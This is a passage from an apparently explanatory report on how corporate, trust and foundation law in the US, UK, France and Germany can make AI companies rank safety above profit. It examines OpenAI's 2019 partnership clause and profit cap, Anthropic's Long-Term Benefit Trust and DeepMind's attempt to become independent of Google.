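Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore judges the company against standards it chose itself. The public has no right to see the statement. The charter or bylaws can require more frequent statements, publication, or certification by an outside body.

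Section 366 requires little reporting on a safety commitment by default. A company can develop, release and retire a model between two statements, and it does not have to report test results for any particular model. An AI company could use the optional provisions to promise a public statement every six months and have independent evaluators check it. This would cost very little compared with the rest of its spending.

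### How PBCs behave in practice

Researchers know much more about who founds and funds PBCs than about how their directors make decisions. In *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) identified every PBC registered in Delaware up to the end of 2024, more than 6,000, and matched them to venture capital investment records. PBCs made up roughly 1% of the corporations formed in the state since 2013. About 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years of founding, compared with 5.6% of ordinary startups. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for industry, location and founding year.

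Investors may ignore PBC status, or some of them may want it. Chen and Mezzanotti found evidence that some want it. Funds with a stated social aim were more likely to invest in PBCs, and investment fell in states that restricted public pension funds from considering anything except returns. Among startups that converted to PBC status and also raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted after the first investment, when investors often had a veto over such changes. In an earlier study, *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon argued more cautiously that PBC status might be only a secondary factor for venture capitalists.

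Venture-backed PBCs also did at least as well for their investors as comparable companies when the investors sold. The balancing duty may therefore change little, since investors should on average have done worse if it regularly made directors give up profit. But founders who choose the form may run unusually good companies, which would hide a real cost to investors. Chen and Mezzanotti note that nothing guarantees a PBC will operate differently from an ordinary company, because the law lets managers decide how to balance competing interests.

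Few PBCs have reached the stock market. The law firm Weil's 2026 note *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are listed or plan to be. Dammann compared the charters of all 19 PBCs that had ever traded publicly, excluding shell companies formed to buy other businesses, with those of ordinary companies of similar size and age from the same states, 359 charters in all. Dammann looked for provisions that could strengthen the social commitment beyond what the statute does, such as obstacles to amending the charter, shares with extra votes, and protection for the board against pressure from stockholders. Some PBCs had several of these provisions, some had none, and most fell in between.

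PBCs whose law firms had more experience with the form were more likely to have such provisions. Dammann infers that weak charters may partly reflect inexperience, and urges regulators not to tighten the rules yet. But more committed companies may also seek out more experienced lawyers, in which case the lawyers' experience would explain less of the difference in charters than it appears to.

None of these studies is based on observing a board choose between profit and its public benefit, so they cannot settle whether the public benefit corporation form changes decisions. Critics described by Dorff and colleagues believe it merely lets companies "green wash" ordinary profit-seeking.

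### LLCs and the freedom to rewrite duties

A contract called the operating agreement governs an LLC, and the owners, called members, can manage the company themselves or appoint a manager. If the agreement does not address the manager's duties, Delaware courts borrow the duties of loyalty and care from corporate law, as Weil's *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in an LLC Operating Agreement* explains. An LLC that has not changed these defaults gives safety no more priority than an ordinary corporation does.

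But the members can change almost everything in the LLC agreement. Section 18-1101 of Delaware's LLC statute (reproduced by FindLaw) sets a policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". It lets the agreement expand, restrict or eliminate a manager's duties, including fiduciary ones. The only duty the agreement cannot remove is the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which stops a party from defeating the bargain in ways the contract did not foresee.

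Drafters could use this freedom to write any of the rules from the previous section directly into the agreement. They could forbid the manager to consider profit in safety decisions and state that members accept any loss that follows. The advantage of an LLC is that a court will enforce what the members wrote without first asking whether it fits a mandatory duty to stockholders or a duty to balance competing interests. But drafters could also use the same freedom to remove every duty to outsiders and leave safety out.

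Under Delaware law, an LLC agreement eliminates fiduciary duties only if the intention to do so is "plain and unambiguous", according to Morris James' *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties*. Weil adds that parties can waive a duty in one clause and reimpose it in another. An agreement that put safety first in one clause and told the manager to act in the members' best interests in another would invite a lawsuit over which clause controls.

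### OpenAI's precedence clause of 2019

OpenAI used this contractual freedom when it opened its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the business and limited partners contribute money. Delaware lets partnership agreements change duties in the same way as LLC agreements (LegalFix, *6 DE Code § 17-1101*). The nonprofit wholly owned the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes a further subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The same nonprofit-owned company managed OpenAI LLC under an operating agreement with similar terms.

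Investors and employees received documents that began with a large purple box, whose text Aprill and colleagues reproduce. Like the later LLC clause quoted in the previous section, the text put the mission and the principles in the OpenAI Charter before any obligation to make a profit, but it placed this duty on the general partner, not on the company itself. It also warned that the partnership "may never make a profit" and let the general partner reinvest all cash flow in research without owing anything to the limited partners.

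OpenAI LLC's operating agreement advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI.

In the release example, an OpenAI limited partner who lost money through the delay would have no case, having agreed in advance that the mission came first. A PBC's board would also win a suit over the delay. But suppose the managers believed that delay served the mission better and released anyway for the revenue. A PBC's directors could defend this as a balance between mission and profit, whereas OpenAI's general partner would have broken the agreement, which required it to put the mission first.

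The clause still left room to argue that the mission itself needs revenue. But according to OpenAI (2019), only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay money out to investors and employees. This rule is stricter than section 365(c), which lets PBC directors vote on balancing decisions even if they own stock.

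Tax law gave OpenAI another reason to honour the ranking. The nonprofit was a tax-exempt charity, and a federal appeals court had held in a case about a hospital group that a charity that keeps control of a partnership is presumed to use it mainly for charitable purposes. Aprill and colleagues argue that OpenAI drafted its agreements with such rules in mind. OpenAI said in its tax filings that the partnership agreement gave the charity's purposes priority over maximising profits for the other partners. Aprill and colleagues also warn that the structure would have no effect unless the board members fulfilled their duties to the nonprofit.

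### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI's 2019 agreements also capped each investor's returns and gave the nonprofit everything above the cap. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. If that stake produced $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion.

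OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected it to be lower in later rounds. It declined to disclose the cap for Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, according to Fortune (2019). A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, recalls that by 2021 Altman put the cap in single digits, apparently for new investors. The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared. At that rate, a cap of 5 would pass 30 after ten years.

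OpenAI's profit cap was meant for a future in which AGI produced enormous wealth. Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes Altman saying in 2020 that AGI might capture "all future value in the universe", which no single group of investors should own. In testimony to Congress in 2023, Altman listed the cap among OpenAI's safeguards, along with nonprofit control, a majority-independent board, the directors' duty to the mission, and a rule that the nonprofit would govern AGI.

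The cap protected safety only indirectly. Below the limit, an investor gained from every extra dollar that an early release brought in, just as in an ordinary company. Near the limit, the investor had less reason to gamble. Suppose, with invented figures, that the investor with the $1 billion limit could choose between a certain $1 billion and an even chance of $2.5 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $1.25 billion on average, so an investor who cares only about the average would take it. With the cap, it is worth $500 million, and the investor would prefer the certain $1 billion.

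The nonprofit had the opposite financial incentive. It would receive nothing from the safe choice and an average of $750 million from the gamble. The cap therefore moved part of the financial reward for risk from the investors to the nonprofit, which controlled the company, and left the nonprofit's duty to its mission as the restraint on its risk-taking. OpenAI dropped the caps in its 2025 restructuring, when the nonprofit and the investors all received conventional equity.

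### The three forms against the five tests

The table compares what each form provides by default with what drafters can add.

| Test | Ordinary corporation | PBC | LLC or limited partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule states an order of purposes | Stockholders come first. A charter can limit specific acts, but probably cannot put the public first | No order by default. Directors balance three interests | Any order the agreement sets. OpenAI's put the mission before profit |
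| Someone independent applies it | Stockholders choose the board. A charter can move some powers elsewhere | The same. Owning stock does not by itself disqualify a director | The agreement can name an independent manager, as OpenAI's did |
| Those it restrains cannot easily remove it | The board and a majority of the voting stock can normally amend the charter | The same. Since 2020 the statute has not required a larger majority to give up PBC status | Depends on the agreement's own rules for amendment |
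| Someone can enforce it | Stockholders, who mostly care about returns | Stockholders with a large enough stake. The public has no claim | The parties, and anyone else to whom the agreement gives the right |
| Those who apply it get the information they need | The board depends on management. No report on safety | The board depends on management. Stockholders get a statement at least every two years | Whatever reports the agreement requires |

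## Ranking duties in charities, purpose trusts and foundations

A corporation or an LLC exists for its owners unless its founders specify otherwise. Charities, and some trusts and foundations, have no owners, so the people who run them don't have to weigh stockholders' profit against the purpose. Their duty from the start is to put the purpose first. Whether safety also comes first depends on how the founders worded the purpose.

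### The duty of obedience

US charities take two main legal forms. In a charitable trust, trustees hold property that they must use for the purpose in the trust document. A nonprofit corporation has a charter and a board, like a business, but no stockholders. Its directors owe the usual duties of care and loyalty, plus a duty of obedience, which requires them to carry out the purpose in the charter and keep the assets for it. Some lawyers treat obedience as part of loyalty, since a charity's directors owe their loyalty to a purpose.

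A New York court applied this duty in 1999 to the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital. The hospital's land had become very valuable, and the directors planned to close the hospital, sell the property and open clinics elsewhere. The clinics would also have helped patients, but the judge refused to approve the sale because the directors' job was to continue the specialist hospital's mission rather than find the best charitable use for the money.

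Delaware's leading case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), about a family foundation. Not For Private Gain quotes the state Supreme Court's view that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that clearly threatens those goals is outside the corporation's powers, even if disinterested directors approved it. In a PBC, by contrast, approval by informed, disinterested directors is almost a complete defence.

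*Oberly* also limits the duty. The court judged the foundation's directors by corporate standards, which are more lenient than those for trustees, and declined to second-guess honest decisions about how to serve the purpose. If a charity owned the model in the earlier release example, its directors could not release it early just to earn the $600 million. They could still argue that the money would pay for safety research, and a court would usually accept that argument if they believed it.

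### The ban on private gain

A charity can make a profit and pay its staff market salaries, but it cannot distribute the profit to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this rule the nondistribution constraint in 1980. Latsonas quotes a recent restatement of the law under which no shareholder or member of a nonprofit can have a right to its assets, profits or earnings. A charity must also follow a similar rule to be exempt from federal tax.

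The ban on distributing profits supports the duty of obedience by removing a motive to breach it, because a charity's directors have no shares that rise in value when a product ships early. But directors may still want the prestige of being first, and employees can hold equity in a subsidiary, as OpenAI's did after 2019.

### OpenAI's 2015 certificate

OpenAI's founders filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The full text is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit sent to California's charity regulator. Under Article Three, OpenAI's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology was to benefit the public, and the corporation would seek to release it as open source "when applicable". The article also states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any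 person".

Article Five irrevocably dedicates OpenAI's property to those purposes and bars any part of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. If OpenAI closed, any assets left after paying its debts would go to another tax-exempt nonprofit or to a government for a public purpose. Article Six does not allow OpenAI to have stock.

The certificate therefore ranks the purpose above private gain about as firmly as a founding document can. It does not rank safety above anything, and its statement of purpose mentions neither "safety" nor "artificial general intelligence". If the board had published the code of a dangerous model in 2016, it could have pointed out that the founders had set up OpenAI to distribute AI technology. In the 2017 form, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, but this described its activities and did not change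 the certificate.

In 2020 OpenAI changed its purpose to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Not For Private Gain argues that building AGI is only a means under this wording, so directors must give it up if humanity would do better without it. OpenAI's separate Charter makes a similar promise, to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project with similar values if it comes close to AGI first. A charity's directors could keep this promise without wronging any owner. The amended wording still leaves directors to decide how much risk humanity should accept for the benefits.

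OpenAI's original bylaws also made the serving directors the corporation's only members. Only members could elect or remove directors, so nobody outside the board could vote out a director who misread the corporation's purpose.

### How a charity can hold a business

A charity may own a business if it uses its share of the profits for its charitable purpose. Since 1969, US tax law has generally limited a private foundation and its insiders to 20% of a company's voting stock. Since 2018, a foundation has been allowed to own an entire business under certain conditions, including that the profits go to charity. These limits do not apply to public charities, which include hospitals and universities. OpenAI classified its nonprofit as a public charity.

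The charity must also get fair value for whatever it puts into the business, or it would be making a gift to the investors. According to OpenAI's 2020 tax filing, the nonprofit licensed technology to its partnership and received an interest of matching value, including its controlling interest. OpenAI had the licence independently appraised, and a majority of its independent directors approved the deal.

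After such a deal, the charity's directors must still use their control for its purpose. According to Not For Private Gain, they can consider investors' interests when that helps the mission, but not at the mission's expense. One reason OpenAI's leaders gave for restructuring was that the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", which is good evidence that the duty had some force. But OpenAI (2025) told California's Attorney General that it had changed its structure to pursue the mission in competition with profit-seeking rivals, so its leaders could present escaping the duty as a way to fulfil it.

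A ranking duty also protects only what the founder wrote down. In 2002 the trustees of the charity that controls the Hershey chocolate company explored selling it. The charity exists to run a school for children in need, and spreading its money over many investments would have made the school's income safer, so the trustees' duty to the school gave them no reason to keep the company. Pennsylvania's Attorney General went to court over the effect on the company's home town, a judge temporarily blocked a sale, and the trustees dropped the plan. An AI charity whose purpose was simply to fund good works could sell its laboratory to the highest bidder without breaching its duty.

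### Trustees with several purposes

Trust law has long dealt with trustees who must serve two interests at once. A typical family trust pays income to a widow for life and then passes to the children. If the fund is worth $10 million, bonds would pay her $500,000 a year and leave the children $10 million, while shares might pay her $200,000 a year and double the fund before she dies. The trustee owes both sides a duty of impartiality, which forbids neglecting either side but does not require treating them equally. A court will accept most mixtures of bonds and shares.

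The settlor, the person who creates the trust, can replace that duty with a ranking. If the trust document puts the widow's comfort first, even if nothing is left for the children, the trustee should buy the bonds and may have to spend the capital as well. Delaware's trust statute, like its LLC statute, has a policy of giving maximum effect to the document's terms. A settlor could therefore instruct trustees to choose the safer course on AI even if the company's shares became worthless. Without that instruction, trustees who had to serve both safety and profit would be in much the same position as the directors of a PBC.

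### Trusts with no beneficiaries

For most of its history, the law refused to recognise private trusts for a purpose because, as an English court explained in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a trust needs somebody in whose favour a judge can enforce it. Charitable trusts were an exception because a public official could act for the public.

Delaware removed this obstacle with Section 3556 of Title 12 of its code, which Morley and colleagues cite as the basis for Anthropic's Trust. The section allows a trust for a declared purpose even if the purpose is not charitable and the trust has no identifiable beneficiary. The trust document can name who may enforce the trust, and this choice largely determines how useful the trust is to outsiders. A settlor could name a safety institute or a group of scientists, but Anthropic's agreement names the company and groups of its stockholders.

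Patagonia used a purpose trust in 2022, when its founder's family gave away the clothing company. The Patagonia Purpose Trust, which exists to protect the company's values, received all the voting stock, about 2% of the shares. A nonprofit headed by Greg Curtis received the other 98%, which is nonvoting, and spends the dividends on environmental causes. The family gave up its claim on the profits, so the trustees do not have to weigh the environment against the interests of outside investors.

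### The purpose of Anthropic's Trust

The purpose of Anthropic's Trust includes profit. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement, write that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company "combines its pursuit of profit" with its mission and with a commitment to the people it materially affects. Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, says the trustees must ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" the same three interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) keeps the idea of a responsible balance. The trust agreement prevails over any of these summaries, and it has been public since October 2026 as an exhibit to that filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

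This wording gives the trustees a balancing duty. It is in substance the PBC duty applied one level up, since the trustees choose directors who will balance the interests in each decision. A purpose that includes stockholders' returns would also be hard to reconcile with the ban on private gain, which probably explains why the drafters used a purpose trust instead of a charitable one.

The choice limits what trustees can do for safety. Suppose they appointed directors on the understanding that Anthropic would release nothing until the risk of serious harm fell below 0.01%, whatever the cost. A large group of long-standing stockholders could argue that the trustees had abandoned profit instead of combining it with the mission. Trustees with a duty to rank the mission above profit could easily answer that argument.

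The duty leaves trustees free to favour safety heavily. They could in good faith look for directors who give a dollar of harm to outsiders as much weight as ten dollars of profit, which in the release example would lower the break-even harm from $75 billion to $7.5 billion. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they are more likely than investors to choose such directors. But the purpose does not require them to, and their successors could reasonably prefer directors who give harm less weight.

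Anthropic expected the Trust to leave ordinary commercial strategy alone and concentrate on extreme events. In 2023 it gave the example that trustees could ensure the company's leaders had incentives to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, instead of "prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives". This would keep speed from being the company's top priority without requiring that safety take its place.

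According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe that safety and commercial success go together. If they are right, a clause putting safety first would have cost investors almost nothing, and it would matter only when they are wrong. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. The founders' best defence is probably that ranking the purposes in the Trust alone would achieve little, because the directors whom the trustees appoint would still owe the PBC's balancing duty. But the founders could have ranked the purposes in both the Trust and the company's charter, at least for some decisions. OpenAI's charter now does this for safety and security issues, under a condition that the California Attorney General (2025) obtained.

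The mission half of the balance is also very broad. In 2021, Anthropic's founding documents gave the stated benefit as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026). The newer wording gives more support to a director worried about catastrophe, but a director who wants to release a medical model quickly can cite it just as well.

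### Foundations that own companies

Foundations in northern Europe have controlled large commercial companies for more than a century. Researchers call these industrial foundations. They have no owners and hold a controlling stake in a business, usually because the founder gave them the shares. Four well-known examples rank their purposes differently.

| Foundation | Company | Purposes | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
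| Novo Nordisk Foundation, Denmark | Novo Nordisk (medicines) | A stable basis for the companies' business and research; grants for science, humanitarian and social causes | About 28% of the capital, about three quarters of the votes |
| Carlsberg Foundation, Denmark | Carlsberg (beer) | Scientific research, with a duty to keep control of the brewery | About 30% of the capital, about three quarters of the votes |
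| Robert Bosch Stiftung, Germany | Bosch (engineering) | Charitable work only | About 94% of the capital, no votes |
| Carl Zeiss Stiftung, Germany | Zeiss and Schott (optics and glass) | The companies' lasting success, duties to their employees, support for science | All the shares |

Bosch separates the two roles most sharply. The charity receives most of the dividends, while a separate trust company with a negligible financial stake holds about 93% of the votes. Anthropic's Trust resembles that trust company because it has power over the board and no claim on profits. Founders can also set very specific rules. Ernst Abbe, the physicist who created the Zeiss foundation, limited the top managers' pay to ten times the average worker's wage. J. C. Jacobsen, who founded Carlsberg, imposed a ranking duty when he told the brewery to pursue perfection in brewing regardless of immediate profit.

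In most of these foundations, the company's survival ranks high. The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes in October 2025, when Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its rival Eli Lilly. After a dispute over how quickly to renew the company's board, the chair and the other independent directors announced they would leave, and the foundation's chair took over as the company's chair. The other shareholders, who held more than 70% of the capital, could not have stopped this. The episode shows that a foundation can replace a board within weeks, but the foundation did it for commercial reasons.

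### What the studies found

Most research has found that foundation-owned companies do not perform badly, although economists once expected them to because nobody at the top gains personally from higher profits. Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) starts from earlier findings that these companies are on average about as profitable as investor-controlled ones, and compares 113 of them in Denmark from 2003 to 2008 to see which did best. Companies performed better where there was more "managerial distance", meaning a clearer separation between the foundation's board and the company's management. The paper suggests that a separate board judges the company much as an outside owner would. OpenAI has little of this distance because its foundation and company boards largely overlap.

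*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundations keep their companies longer than other owners do. The companies also borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. Supporters of the model often cite a Danish estimate that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. The gap surely overstates the effect of foundation ownership, since founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded.

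The low borrowing shows that foundations are careful with the company's money, but it is little evidence of how careful they are with other people's safety, which none of these studies measured.

### Raising very large sums

Foundation-owned companies mostly grow by reinvesting their profits, whereas AI companies need tens of billions of dollars before they make a profit. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, and Anthropic had raised more than a thousand times as much from investors by mid-2026. The Danish results come from companies that seldom had to raise large sums before making a profit, so the results are weak evidence about how a foundation behaves when it depends on new investors every year.

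Voting rights are the easier part. If a foundation's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a foundation with a fraction f of the capital has 10f / (10f + 1 − f) of the votes. With 24% of the capital it has 76% of the votes, and it keeps a majority until its share of the capital falls to one eleventh, about 9%. Anthropic's Trust avoids this limit because its power to elect directors does not depend on how much of the company it owns. But the Trust has no wealth to support the company in a crisis, as a rich foundation could, so the company would have to find money elsewhere if it delayed a release.

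Carlsberg is the closest precedent for a foundation whose company needed a great deal of capital at once. For most of its history, the Carlsberg Foundation had to own more than half of the brewery's capital. In 2007 it changed its charter to allow a stake as low as 25%, provided it kept 51% of the votes. The next year Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares, then roughly $6 billion, to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation kept control of the company, but only by relaxing its ownership rule.

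## Company forms outside the United States

A Delaware company that wants a wider purpose than its stockholders' profit can become a PBC. British companies don't need a special form, because any of them can state a wider purpose in its articles of association, the equivalent of a charter. France created a separate status for companies with a wider purpose in 2019, and Germany is considering a type of company whose profits nobody can take out. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX are all American, so these laws are mostly alternatives they did not choose. But Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, began as a British company, and its founders spent years trying to move it into a different legal structure.

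### Britain: success for the members, or another purpose

By default, section 172(1) of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to do what they honestly believe is most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its members as a whole. In most companies the members are the shareholders. Directors must also "have regard to" other matters, including long-term consequences, employees, suppliers and customers, and the community and the environment. These matters count only insofar as they help directors judge what is good for the members. The official notes to the Act call this approach "enlightened shareholder value". In the earlier release example, an honest British board could choose either the launch or the three-month delay, much like a board in Delaware.

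Under section 172(2), to the extent that a company exists for a purpose other than its members' benefit, its directors must pursue that purpose instead. The subsection applies to any company, not only charities. An AI company with ordinary shareholders could therefore write into its articles that its purpose is to make advanced AI safe, and that this purpose takes priority over the members' financial interests whenever the two conflict. An ordinary Delaware corporation that tried this would probably face a challenge from its stockholders.

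The articles have to rank safety and profit. If they only named both, directors would have to judge in good faith how far each one applied, which would be close to a PBC's balancing duty.

Section 171 adds two stricter rules. The first requires directors to follow the company's constitution, mainly its articles. If the articles set a 0.5% risk ceiling, directors who release a model above it breach section 171, however good their reasons. Section 172 is more lenient, because directors do not breach it by honestly misjudging what serves the company's purpose. A British company that wants a firm limit should therefore write it into its articles as a prohibition, not only as a purpose.

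The second rule is that directors may use a power only for the purpose for which they hold it. In *Howard Smith v Ampol* (1974), an Australian case that reached the Privy Council in London, two shareholders with about 55% of a company opposed a takeover bid that its directors preferred. The directors issued new shares to the friendly bidder, which cut the pair's stake to about 37%. The directors had nothing personal to gain, but the court cancelled the new shares because directors hold the power to issue shares mainly to raise money, and these directors had used it to break up a majority. An AI company's board therefore could not dilute impatient investors, even for the sake of safety, unless the articles gave it a power for that purpose. The rule can also protect safety, because a committee that holds a power to stop releases in order to protect the public may not set that power aside to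 get a better launch date.

Enforcement is the weak point. As Southgate explains in *Company law and corporate governance*, directors owe these duties to the company, not to shareholders or anyone else, so the right to sue belongs to the company. Boards rarely sue their own directors, so the Act lets a member bring the claim on the company's behalf if a court gives permission. Any member can apply, even one with a single share. The court must refuse permission if a director acting under section 172 would not pursue the claim, but if the company's articles put safety first, that hypothetical director should care about safety too. A safety charity with one share would therefore have a real argument against directors who released a model early for the revenue. But the other members could usually defeat the claim by ratifying the directors' conduct, which takes only a simple majority vote.

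### Guarantee companies and community interest companies

A company limited by guarantee has members but no share capital, so nobody can buy control of it. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. British charities and clubs often use this form, as does the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. If the company is also a charity, its members may owe it duties. In *Lehtimäki v Cooper* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the members of a charitable guarantee company owed it a duty of loyalty, and ordered one of them to vote for a $360 million grant.

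The UK Parliament created the community interest company (CIC) in 2004 for businesses that serve a community. A company can be a CIC only if a reasonable person might think it carries on its activities for the community's benefit. Its asset lock forbids it to transfer assets for less than market value, except to another asset-locked body or for the community's benefit. A CIC can't become an ordinary company and can only dissolve or convert into another asset-locked form, chiefly a charity.

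| Form | Can the articles put safety first? | What investors can receive | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company limited by shares | Yes, under section 172(2) | Any lawful dividend | The company, or a member with the court's permission |
| Company limited by guarantee | Yes, under section 172(2) | No shares to buy. Lenders receive interest | The same, plus the charity regulator if the company is a charity |
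| Community interest company | Yes, if the company passes the community test | Dividends of up to 35% of distributable profits in total | The same as for shares, plus the CIC Regulator |

The CIC Regulator is the only public official in this table whose job includes enforcing a trading company's purpose. If a CIC is mismanaged or stops pursuing its community objects, the Regulator can sue in the company's name, remove directors, appoint a manager or ask a court to wind the company up. By law, the Regulator may use these powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in CICs. The office was also set up for social enterprises, so it has no obvious ability to assess a frontier model.

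The dividend limit would also weaken the motive to rush a release. In the release example, investors in a CIC could receive at most $210 million of the $600 million that an early launch earns. For the same reason, few investors would fund a frontier laboratory organized as a CIC, and no leading AI developer has tried the form.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders had worried about who would control its work, and Hodson's 2019 magazine profile, *DeepMind and Google*, reported a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google's account of the profile, the two companies signed it the year before the purchase. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and to give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

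The founders then went beyond seeking a contract and tried to make DeepMind independent of Google. According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, Hassabis and a co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards independence, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go (Axios, *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, 2026). The options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). In Britain, that structure is usually a guarantee company. If DeepMind had become one, Google would have owned no shares in it and would have had to rely on contracts for access to the technology.

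Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind told its staff in late April, according to the Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The Journal, which relied on unnamed sources, described the decision as one of several moves by large technology companies to tighten their control over AI research. Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, which is very different from an independent board with sole control of AGI.

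Google owned DeepMind and paid for its research, so DeepMind could become independent only if Google agreed, and Google did not need a strong reason to refuse. The outside money was also small compared with what AI development later required. By mid-2026, Anthropic had raised more than 140 times the amount Hoffman pledged.

British law would not have protected the founders even if Google had agreed to put safety first in DeepMind's articles. Shareholders can normally change the articles with 75% of the votes. A company can entrench a clause by setting a stricter condition for changing it, but section 22 of the Companies Act 2006 still allows any change that all the members agree to. The parent of a wholly owned subsidiary is its only member, so it can remove the clause on its own. It can also dismiss the directors by a simple vote, and the directors it appoints would decide whether the subsidiary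 sues the parent over a broken agreement. The simplest fix is to give one share to an independent body, so that the parent is no longer the only member, and to entrench both the safety clause and that body's rights.

Google's money let DeepMind's scientists do research without worrying much about revenue, which independence might not have allowed. Axios suggested that Hassabis's failure to break away from Google may have become his greatest strength. But a parent company can withdraw this protection from revenue pressure whenever its own position changes. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023 as it tried to respond to ChatGPT. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside, and according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, would report to Google's chief executive. In Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having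 an identity crisis* (2026), several engineers said they feared the separation between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

Google has accepted a looser arrangement with a laboratory it never owned. Google's former chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in the same reshuffle to found Discovery Loop, an independent PBC in which Google will invest.

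### France: a mission with two watchdogs

A French company can call itself a *société à mission*, a company with a mission, if it meets the conditions in article L210-10 of the Commercial Code. Its articles must state a *raison d'être*, or reason for existing, and one or more social and environmental objectives. The articles must also set up a mission committee, separate from the board, with at least one employee on it. The committee can demand any document it needs to follow the company's progress, and it reports once a year to the shareholders' meeting. Companies with fewer than 50 employees can appoint one person instead of a committee.

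An independent outside body then checks whether the company has met its objectives and publishes an opinion. For most companies, the first check must come within 18 months and later ones at least every two years. A Delaware PBC reports on itself, and only to its stockholders.

The sanction for failure is mild. If the outside body finds that the company has missed an objective, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to make the company stop using the title. Few systems let so many people go to court over a company's purpose, but under this rule they can only get the title removed. Suppose an AI company adopted the objective of never releasing a model with more than a 0.5% risk of serious harm, and then released the 1% model from the example. The outside body might report the breach a year or more later, and the company would lose its title but keep the $600 million.

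The articles can have more effect than the title, because directors of a French public company are liable for breaches of its articles. The company could claim damages from directors who ignored a clear limit. Outsiders' claims are much harder to win, because French courts generally require them to show a serious fault outside a director's normal functions.

French law requires directors to manage every company in its own interest while considering social and environmental issues. It does not rank the mission above profit, but leaves any such ranking to the company's articles. Becoming a *société à mission* did little to restrain investors at Danone, the food group. More than 99% of the votes at its 2020 meeting favoured the change. Less than a year later, after activist funds complained about the company's results, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed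 the change, though Danone kept the status.

### Germany: a company with locked assets

The German proposal targets owners' motives rather than directors' duties. Many German founders want to pass a company on without letting later owners sell it or drain its profits. An ordinary company can adopt rules against this, but its shareholders can vote to remove them, as taz's *Neue Unternehmensform* notes. The current workaround is a foundation with a "golden share", usually a small stake that carries a veto. *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary motion from the Greens, describes this workaround as expensive and legally uncertain. The motion cites a survey of 417 family businesses in which 72% favoured a new form and 42% could imagine using it.

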